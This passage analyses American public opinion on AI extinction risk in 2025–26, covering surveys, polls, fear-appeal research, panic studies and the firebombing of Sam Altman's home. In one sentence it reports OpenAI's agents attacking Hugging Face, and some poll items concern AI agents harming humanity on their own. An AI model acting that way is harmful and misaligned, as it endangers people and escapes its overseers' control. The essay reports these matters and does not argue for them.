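This is the best evidence that more Americans now connect AI with extinction, because the wording stayed the same and participants were not prompted with the idea. The estimates are still rough. Each round had about 300 participants from Prolific, the recruitment website that Hoes and Gilardi also used, so the true rise between the last two rounds could be anywhere from three to 17 points. Awareness probably rose in 2026, but it is less clear that it rose faster than before, as the Observatory claims in its headline. The Observatory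 also calls the acceleration speculative and says some participants plainly did not take the questions seriously.

The question also measures what comes to mind rather than what people believe. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible may still name AI because there are three lines to fill. Someone who gives AI a one in ten chance of killing everyone may leave it out because she thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to do so.

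### Ten news items

The Observatory also tested whether news coverage changes people's minds. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the group, each with 50 American or Dutch adults recruited through Prolific. Each survey used a single video or article. The material included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a 500-word explainer from Vox and three pieces from Dutch newspapers.

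Participants listed likely causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century. They then read an article or watched a video about AI existential risk and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. About 40 per cent of participants moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26 to 64 per cent depending on the article or video. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

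The study had no control group, so some people might have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. A participant who has just watched a film about AI killing everyone can also guess what the survey is about, and may list AI because it is fresh in her mind. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, though Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Readers of the summary found other problems. One noted that the study counted any rise in a person's estimate as a success, however small, but treated a fall as no change. Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Readers also disagreed about why the CNN clip did so well, and fifty people per item is too few to settle the question. One credited Hawking's reputation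 as a genius, but another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, people who read headlines about extinction rated the danger slightly higher than a control group did. A short warning can therefore change what people say they believe, at least for the next few minutes.

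### An evening at Harvard

The talk by Soares that MIRI's newsletter said had "made waves" took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the figures that the newsletter left out. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

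Before and after the event, people answered the same anonymous questions on their phones. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming the companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

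The average answer rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 range, or from 50 to 70 per cent if each range counts as its midpoint. That 20-point rise overstates how persuasive the talk was, because the median can only move by a whole range.

People who knew least about the subject moved most:

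| Had heard about the risk before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn the public, since most of the public are newcomers. A sceptic could reply that the argument works best on people who have not yet heard the objections. The experts' answers don't settle this, because only two experts changed their answers and the experts rated their own expertise.

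The audience was also unusual, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was 50 per cent before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent, although they were not asked to assume that the companies would go unimpeded. Like the Observatory's study, this one had no control group and no later check. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper, and he and Kestin acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

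They also asked people whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of voters agreed, compared with only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But people can agree with the statement without putting AI ahead of anything else, so agreement is a poor measure of priority.

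A message that convinces people of the danger may not be the one that makes them support action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested messages with different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the message's credibility did most to raise their sense of the risk. Showing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for their support for regulation.

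### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had helped train models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, recounts what followed.

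The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that he and his colleagues did earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He estimated the chance of this happening in the coming ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic was doing what it could, he wrote, but it still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, and it was not clear that the company was on course to find one. People who favoured waiting for a plan had advised against this kind of public warning.

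CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all covered the story. On 9 September the Guardian examined how seriously to take it. It spoke to people who shared the concern, such as Stuart Russell, and to critics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. By 12 September Vox had a headline about the week "the AI freakout went mainstream". That weekend Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were frightened and that some had looked at buying rural property. He said his worst case was two years away, and described one scenario that might take only six months to a year.

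Also on 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea. President Trump did not. When asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said no, but that he was concerned about losing the AI race. Two days later he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and he soon called the fears a hoax.

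In less than a week, Americans heard the warning from people inside the AI companies, saw the companies' leaders largely agree, and heard their president dismiss it. Pollsters were asking them about it by 13 September.

### Five questions about the end of humanity

At least five polls in the year to October 2026 asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. The earliest, reported by SmarterArticles, was YouGov's survey for Yahoo News in October 2025. The magazine The Argument polled registered voters around the start of June for its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Politico commissioned a poll from the London firm Public First, which began interviewing people five days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the poll's results.

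The other two polls came later in the autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll by ABC News and the Washington Post that asked about extinction and four other risks. The version of ABC's report in The Pulse of NH includes the dates and sample size.

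| Poll | When | Sample | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
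| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

A selective choice of polls could make the warnings appear to have worked, with a rise from The Argument's 27 per cent in June to Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September, or to have failed, with a fall from Yahoo's 53 per cent to ABC's 33. Both comparisons are mostly between different questions.

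Politico's 63 per cent includes people who see only a "moderate" risk, whereas ABC's 33 per cent counts only those who rated the risk high or very high, according to a Taiwanese report on the poll, 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent called the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20 per cent called the risk significant, a total of 37 per cent, which is close to ABC's figure a month later. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 per cent were very concerned. In all three autumn polls, then, about a third of Americans, or slightly more, took the danger very seriously.

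Quinnipiac also asked about concern rather than likelihood. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone can reasonably be very concerned and still tell another pollster that this is not likely.

The form of a question can affect people's answers more than several years of news. In 2023, 12 per cent of Americans in the Observatory's April survey named AI without a prompt. About 17 per cent picked it when YouGov let them choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. But 76 per cent of voters told the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov was still using the list in 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows nuclear war well ahead at 55 per cent, followed by climate change at 34 and a pandemic at 26.

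Even identical questions could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of events. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the models became more capable throughout the year, and towns were fighting over data centres before the November elections. The Observatory's latest increase came before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot explain it. The group suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents caused it.

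Quinnipiac asked one question the same way before and after the September warnings. In March and again in September, it asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent said more harm, little changed from March. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings turned people against AI in general, but people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

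SmarterArticles says that belief "rose on cue" after the September warnings, based on the difference between Yahoo's poll and Politico's. The two polls used different questions and were taken 11 months apart, so comparing them cannot show that belief rose, though it may well have.

### Democrats and Republicans

In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. By October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans in ABC's poll saw a high risk of extinction. Because the two polls asked different questions, the wider gap between the parties does not establish that Trump's talk of a hoax politicised the issue, meaning that it made a position on AI risk a mark of party loyalty.

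The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Questions that nearly everyone answers the same way tend to hide differences between groups. A survey published in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 per cent of Republicans, 85 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Those totals include both Republicans who see a slight risk and Democrats who see a terrible one. The 2023 question, which asked only what AI *could eventually* do, was similarly easy to agree with. ABC's question was harder to agree with and might have shown a gap between the parties in July too.

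In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Trump's voters. Most of the president's own voters therefore disagreed with him. They were less willing than Harris voters to support a pause, with 44 per cent in favour compared with 58 per cent.

ABC's poll also found a smaller partisan gap on extinction (16 points) than on economic inequality (30 points), which 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans considered a high risk. Majorities of both parties worried about AI hacking secure computers. These results suggest that some of the partisan gap over AI comes from older disagreements, in this case about the economy.

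Voters may yet divide over AI along party lines. ABC found that 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 19 per cent the Republicans, after the two had been roughly level in April. But 49 per cent trusted neither, so about half the country had no party line on AI to follow.

### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2 per cent who thought it likely and included AI. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction and about 5 per cent of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the real difference could be larger or smaller, but expecting extinction seems to have made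 people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

This was before the summer's incidents and the September warnings. With a limit of two issues, a voter who cares a good deal about AI may still choose the cost of living and health care. She may also doubt that politicians can do anything about extinction, or expect it to happen long after the next election.

People who are worried about AI also tend to rank extinction below its other dangers. In ABC's poll it came last of the five risks:

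- 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.
- 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.
- 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions.
- 54 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality.
- 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

Respondents rated each risk separately, so the list shows how many people considered each one a high risk, not which one they most wanted the government to tackle. Someone who rated both hacking and extinction as high risks may care far more about extinction.

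When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two findings are compatible, since a person can worry about AI acting on its own and worry more about people using it to do harm.

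Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in spring 2026, shows a similar pattern. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Corrupt government officials remained first, AI harming the political process came third, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. The public had clearly learned to fear AI by then, but the highest-ranked AI fears were about politics and the economy.

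Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see how the danger relates to their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms instead. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they have reason to care more about what gets people to act than about what people believe.

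Fear of extinction has not stopped people from using AI. In Yahoo's survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and 63 per cent of all respondents thought AI would probably advance beyond human control. In ABC's poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. Chapman's researchers found that heavy users worried less. David Brancaccio, who reported on the survey for Marketplace, could not tell whether using AI reassures people or people who already like technology use it more.

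People may still mean what they tell pollsters. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on whether a company builds superintelligence. Similarly, someone who fears climate change may vote for a carbon tax but still drive to work because there is no bus.

Many Americans seem willing to support limits that would apply to everyone. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent said AI was good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 per cent wanted to slow AI down and another 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

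People can support these measures without trusting those who warn them. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who talk about the end of humanity mean it, while 26 per cent thought such talk was marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

SmarterArticles takes the lack of boycotts and mass protests as proof that the public's fear is hollow. It cites the small turnout at PauseAI's London protest and a March Gallup survey whose list of 16 national worries did not include AI. But the protest took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, and Gallup's respondents had no option to choose AI. The blog post appeared on 12 October, too soon to tell whether September's warnings would lead to a movement.

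Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, expects opinion to change quickly if people begin to feel the effects of AI themselves. He compares this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, polls showed that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a priority for voters only after a crisis.

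## Fear without a remedy

People who want to wait for a plan often predict that a warning without one will cause panic or despair, or drive a few people to violence. Voters who expect AI to kill everyone but don't rank it among their top two issues show little sign of panic. Despair and violence need separate evidence, because a warning could cause no general panic and still make some teenagers miserable or inspire one attacker.

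### Do people panic?

In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined panic as an acute fear in which people lose control of themselves and flee without thought for anyone else. He found that it was rare in disasters. He thought people needed some hope of escape to panic, and were most likely to do so if they felt powerless, alone and in danger of soon being trapped. Miners who know that their only shaft has collapsed, for example, have nowhere to run. If Quarantelli was right, a person who hears that nothing can stop superintelligence may feel terrible but is unlikely to panic in his sense.

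Later studies mostly support his view. Eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, and newspapers described a stampede. Norris Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, examined police interviews with people who had been there and found that many had tried to help the strangers around them. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for Themselves?*, interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies and heard far more about cooperation than selfishness. Survivors may remember a crowd too kindly, and 21 is a small sample, but studies of many kinds of disaster have found the same thing.

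A more common problem is that people react too slowly. In 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. A young busboy had gone on stage and told the audience to leave, but some of them thought he was part of the comedy act.

Officials nevertheless expect panic. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess's *Elites and Panic* (2008) discusses why, and argues that the people in charge sometimes do more damage through their own fear of the public, for example by withholding information, than the public does by panicking. Sensible flight is also easy to mistake for panic, since a person running from a fire looks much the same either way. An official who keeps a danger secret never finds out how people would have taken the news, and if nothing happens, he may credit the secrecy with keeping them calm. Doctors who never told patients about their cancer couldn't find out how those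 patients would have reacted either.

Unlike with a fire or flood, people can't see the danger from AI, don't know when it will arrive, and hear experts disagree about whether it exists. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a closer comparison, since nobody could see the radiation and the official information was confused. The governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all. About 144,000 people left, according to a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they did so by packing their cars and driving to stay with relatives.

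Evelyn Bromet and colleagues reported in 1982 that, in the year after the evacuation, mothers of young children near the plant suffered more anxiety and depression than mothers who lived near another nuclear plant. The event therefore gives some support to the prediction that a warning about AI will cause distress, even though it counts against the prediction of panic.

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii sent people's phones a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. The warning came with almost no remedy, because most residents had no shelter that could protect them from a nuclear weapon. Many looked for confirmation, rang their families or hid in whatever room seemed safest. In *This Is Not a Drill* (2020), Nickolas Jones and Roxane Silver found that anxiety in residents' tweets rose for as long as the alert lasted, and that for some people it stayed high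 afterwards.

A warning about something that may be years away gives people even less reason to run. If they did panic, they would more likely hoard food, sell shares or withdraw their savings. This can do damage even when each person acts sensibly, because anyone who expects other depositors to empty a bank has good reason to withdraw first. However, investors bought Anthropic's shares when it first sold them to the public, about ten weeks after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the company. They had heard the warning from an insider and were evidently not panicking, though a warning with a date might affect them differently.

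### Why people may look away

The communication researcher Kim Witte gave the most influential account of how fear can backfire in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by frightening them, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Witte's theory, the extended parallel process model, describes what happens when a smoker sees the photograph:

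1. She judges how bad the disease would be and how likely she is to get it. If either seems minor, she loses interest and nothing more happens.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes frightened and considers the action the message recommends, which is to give up smoking. She judges whether giving up would protect her (response efficacy) and whether she could manage it (self-efficacy).
3. If she believes both, she tries to reduce the danger by giving up. Witte called this danger control.
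4. If she doubts either, she tries to reduce her fear instead. She may stop looking at the packet, tell herself that the risk is exaggerated, or get angry with the government for nagging her. Witte called this fear control.

More fear therefore helps only while she feels able to deal with the threat. Once she no longer does, a more frightening photograph makes her more defensive.

Without a path to victory, a warning about AI has low response efficacy. A reader may accept that AI could kill her, then learn that the people building it have no plan for controlling it. If nothing the message recommends seems likely to save her, Witte's model predicts that she will stop reading or decide that the writer is not credible. Even a good plan may not be enough. A nurse in Ohio might believe that a treaty between the United States and China would work but see no way she could bring one about, so her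 self-efficacy would be low.

This is probably the best psychological argument for waiting. But the model is about what people believe, which may have little to do with whether a plan would work. Readers might dismiss a sound treaty as hopeless and feel reassured by a useless company policy. A campaigner who cares only about whether people believe in a remedy therefore has a reason to promise more than she can deliver, which would violate the duty not to mislead. A partial remedy can also be enough. Advice to quit smoking works as a response to the threat of cancer, even though quitting does not guarantee that anyone will avoid it.

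Fear control is also hard to tell from indifference. Many people who think AI will probably drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a leading issue, and there are two possible explanations under Witte's model. Some may have become frightened, found nothing they could do, and put the subject out of their minds. Others may never have become frightened because the danger seems too remote to affect them. A workable request would help the first group, but the second would first need to feel that the danger concerned them. Polls that measure only how likely people think extinction is cannot separate the two groups.

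### Does frightening people backfire?

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. They compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none, and measured whether their attitudes, intentions and behaviour changed in the direction the message recommended.

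The table gives the results as d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The last column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message did better than a randomly chosen person who did not see it, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If fear had no effect, this chance would be 50 per cent.

| Messages | d | Chance of doing better |
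|---|---:|---:|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58% |
| Those that told people the action works or that they could do it | 0.43 | 62% |
| Those that did not | 0.21 | 56% |

Fear appeals had a modest effect, about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something useful, but they worked without that reassurance too. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired overall, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear without a remedy does more harm than good.

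The result is less reassuring about AI because most of the studies concerned health. Smokers who read a leaflet about lung cancer know they can quit, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. People who read a warning about superintelligence may learn that nobody has a solution, and few of the pooled studies tested a message that bleak. The meta-analysis also measured whether people were persuaded, not how they felt afterwards, and someone persuaded to book a cancer test may still lose sleep over it.

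Two other meta-analyses give Witte's model more support. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that people were most defensive when a message was very frightening and low in efficacy. *Threatening Communication* (2013), by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, included only studies that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Increasing the threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), but had no reliable effect when it was low. Very few studies qualified, so the analysis could easily have missed a large harm or a small benefit at low efficacy.

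Given this evidence, an AI warning with no remedy is more likely to have a weak effect than to backfire. The most direct test on AI, the Oxford dissertation on emotional appeals, also supports this conclusion. Showing people that regulation would work seemed to affect their support for it more than fear did.

### Lessons from climate change

Climate change is the nearest well-studied comparison, since it is also slow, disputed and too big for one person to stop. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave 97 students a news article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is basically just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire ending. Apparently they found it easier to reject the science than to accept that innocent children would suffer with no way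 out. This is roughly what Witte would expect, though the study was small and limited to students at one university.

A much larger experiment, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other kind. But people who read them did less of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees. None of the other messages increased tree planting either.

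If AI warnings have similar effects, a bleak message might spread quickly among people who then do little about it. The small protests that followed Yudkowsky's widely read TIME article would fit this pattern. The number of people who share a warning would then be a poor measure of its success.

Young people's distress about the climate is also well documented. *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59 per cent were very or extremely worried, 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about the climate interfered with daily life. Those who thought their governments were failing tended to be more distressed. This might mean that visible government action would help, or that anxious people judge governments more harshly. The survey measured feelings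 about climate change as a whole, so it cannot show how much distress came from warnings and how much from heatwaves and floods.

### Distress about AI

Much less is known about how often AI warnings make people ill or miserable. Most research on AI anxiety concerns jobs. In the American Psychological Association's *2023 Work in America Survey*, 38 per cent of workers worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete, and they were more likely than other workers to feel tense at work. The worry may cause the tension, but people who are already tense may also be more likely to worry about AI.

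For *Existential Anxiety about Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), Jamilah Alkhalifah and colleagues asked 300 people in Saudi Arabia directly about existential fears. More than nine in ten reported anxiety about death or about life losing its meaning because of AI. The researchers did not diagnose anyone, so the result does not mean that nine in ten people have a disorder. They also did not compare people who had heard warnings with people who had not.

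The distress can be serious. By 2023 members of a forum for alignment researchers had compiled a guide to mental health resources for people upset by the problem they were working on. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Forbes in 2025 that she had worried AI would kill her before she could graduate. But these people took a special interest in the arguments and came to public attention because they were distressed, so their cases do not show how a typical reader responds.

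Therapists' reports have the same limitation. A therapist may see ten clients in a month who cannot sleep because of AI, but she does not see the people who read the same articles and slept well. She also cannot easily tell whether the articles caused the anxiety or gave an anxious person something new to worry about. The anxiety could justify treatment in either case, but it would be harm from the warning only if the articles caused it.

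Most experiments on AI warnings did not measure distress, though they could have. A better study would give one group a warning about extinction, a second group the same warning plus something they could do about it, and a third group an unrelated article. It would then measure everyone's anxiety a month later with a standard questionnaire.

Even a rare effect would matter in a mass campaign. If a warning reached 100 million people and caused lasting distress in one in 1,000, it would harm 100,000 people, too small a share for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Someone who thinks the warning might help prevent extinction could still consider that harm justified, but would have much less excuse for carelessly adding to it.

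### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), a man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Neither attack injured anyone. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb.

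The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes the document that police allegedly found on him, whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". In it he argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. According to the complaint, he also admitted trying to kill Altman and wrote that, if the attempt failed, Altman should take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. The document referred to humanity's "impending extinction".

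Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The state's charges are more serious and include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation (Newsday, 2026). In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him.

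His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The defence was not asking for diversion at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and as of the July hearing no court had decided whether he was guilty.

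Journalists from Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI, had interviewed him in January. They found him in an online forum run by the protest group Stop AI, where he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When a reporter asked him to elaborate, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive.

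In the interview he said he had come to fear AI through the arguments of Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, and was worried because their opponents often had no good replies. He thought that if more people knew what he knew, they would band together to stop AI in time. He declined to comment when asked whether people should prevent extinction by whatever means necessary. When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference. The interviewer found him earnest and cogent, but an impression from January is weak evidence of his mental state in April.

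### Did the warning cause the violence?

Some people in the technology industry blamed warnings about AI for the attack on Sam Altman's home. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* called such attacks the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology, and noted that the accused man had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book four months earlier. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a San Francisco newspaper that some criticism of AI was not necessarily responsible and had consequences. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but that people should tone down their rhetoric and tactics, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

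Someone who believes that AI will almost certainly kill eight billion people, and that a few identifiable executives are building it, can see killing those executives as self-defence. Most people who hear that AI may kill everyone will never reason this way, but a mass campaign also reaches people who are unstable or already attracted to violence. If a third of American adults, more than 80 million people, took the danger very seriously and one in ten million of them turned violent, there would be about eight attackers.

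PauseAI condemned the attack and argued for nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Silence from campaigners would not remove the fear, since the heads of AI companies have also talked about extinction. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* likewise argues that governments should take the public's concerns seriously, and criticises police for monitoring local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat.

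Moreno-Gama's history fits both accounts. As critics of prominent people who warn about AI point out, he had learned his beliefs from them. But he had also found groups that offered lawful ways to act, and he apparently used none of them. PauseAI says that he joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He attended no events and joined no campaigns. Duffy reported for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that Stop AI told him he would be banned for discussing violence and that he stopped posting there.

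People who blame the message can say that peaceful groups failed to stop him, and PauseAI can answer that he never really belonged to one. Garry's List claims he held six community roles in PauseAI, while PauseAI says he had no role at all. Both may be describing the same facts, because Discord also uses "role" for a label on a user's account, but a label is not evidence that he did any work for the group.

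An earlier episode is just as hard to interpret. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by a man associated with Stop AI. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said that he was missing and might be a danger to himself or others, though it knew of no specific threat. It had warned the security staff of the major AI companies and publicly begged him to get in touch. Organised activism had not kept him out of trouble, but his fellow activists noticed that something was wrong and warned people, which nobody would have done if he had read the same arguments alone.

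Fear of extinction is also only one of the reasons people attack technology. On 6 April 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". *Beyond Misuse*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, draws on Mauro Lubrano's distinction between three kinds of grievance: lost work and growing inequality, a loss of meaning and identity, and the belief that technology threatens humanity or nature. Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) lists an arson attack by an anarchist cell in November 2025 among recent incidents. If campaigners stopped mentioning extinction, the other grievances would remain.

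The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. They also cannot show whether warnings increase violence. To find out, researchers would need to know how threats against AI companies changed after major warnings, and whether people who joined peaceful groups became less likely to make threats than similar people who did not join. Such violence is so rare that even a good study might need many years of data.

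There is more evidence that some people approve of it. Some X users called the attack justified, and one described the attacker as a hero. GNET (2026), a research network that studies online extremism, also found sympathy for him and reported threats against researchers. Moreno-Gama had noticed in January that many people were willing to excuse Mangione. People who post approval rarely attack anyone, but they may persuade someone considering an attack that others will admire him.

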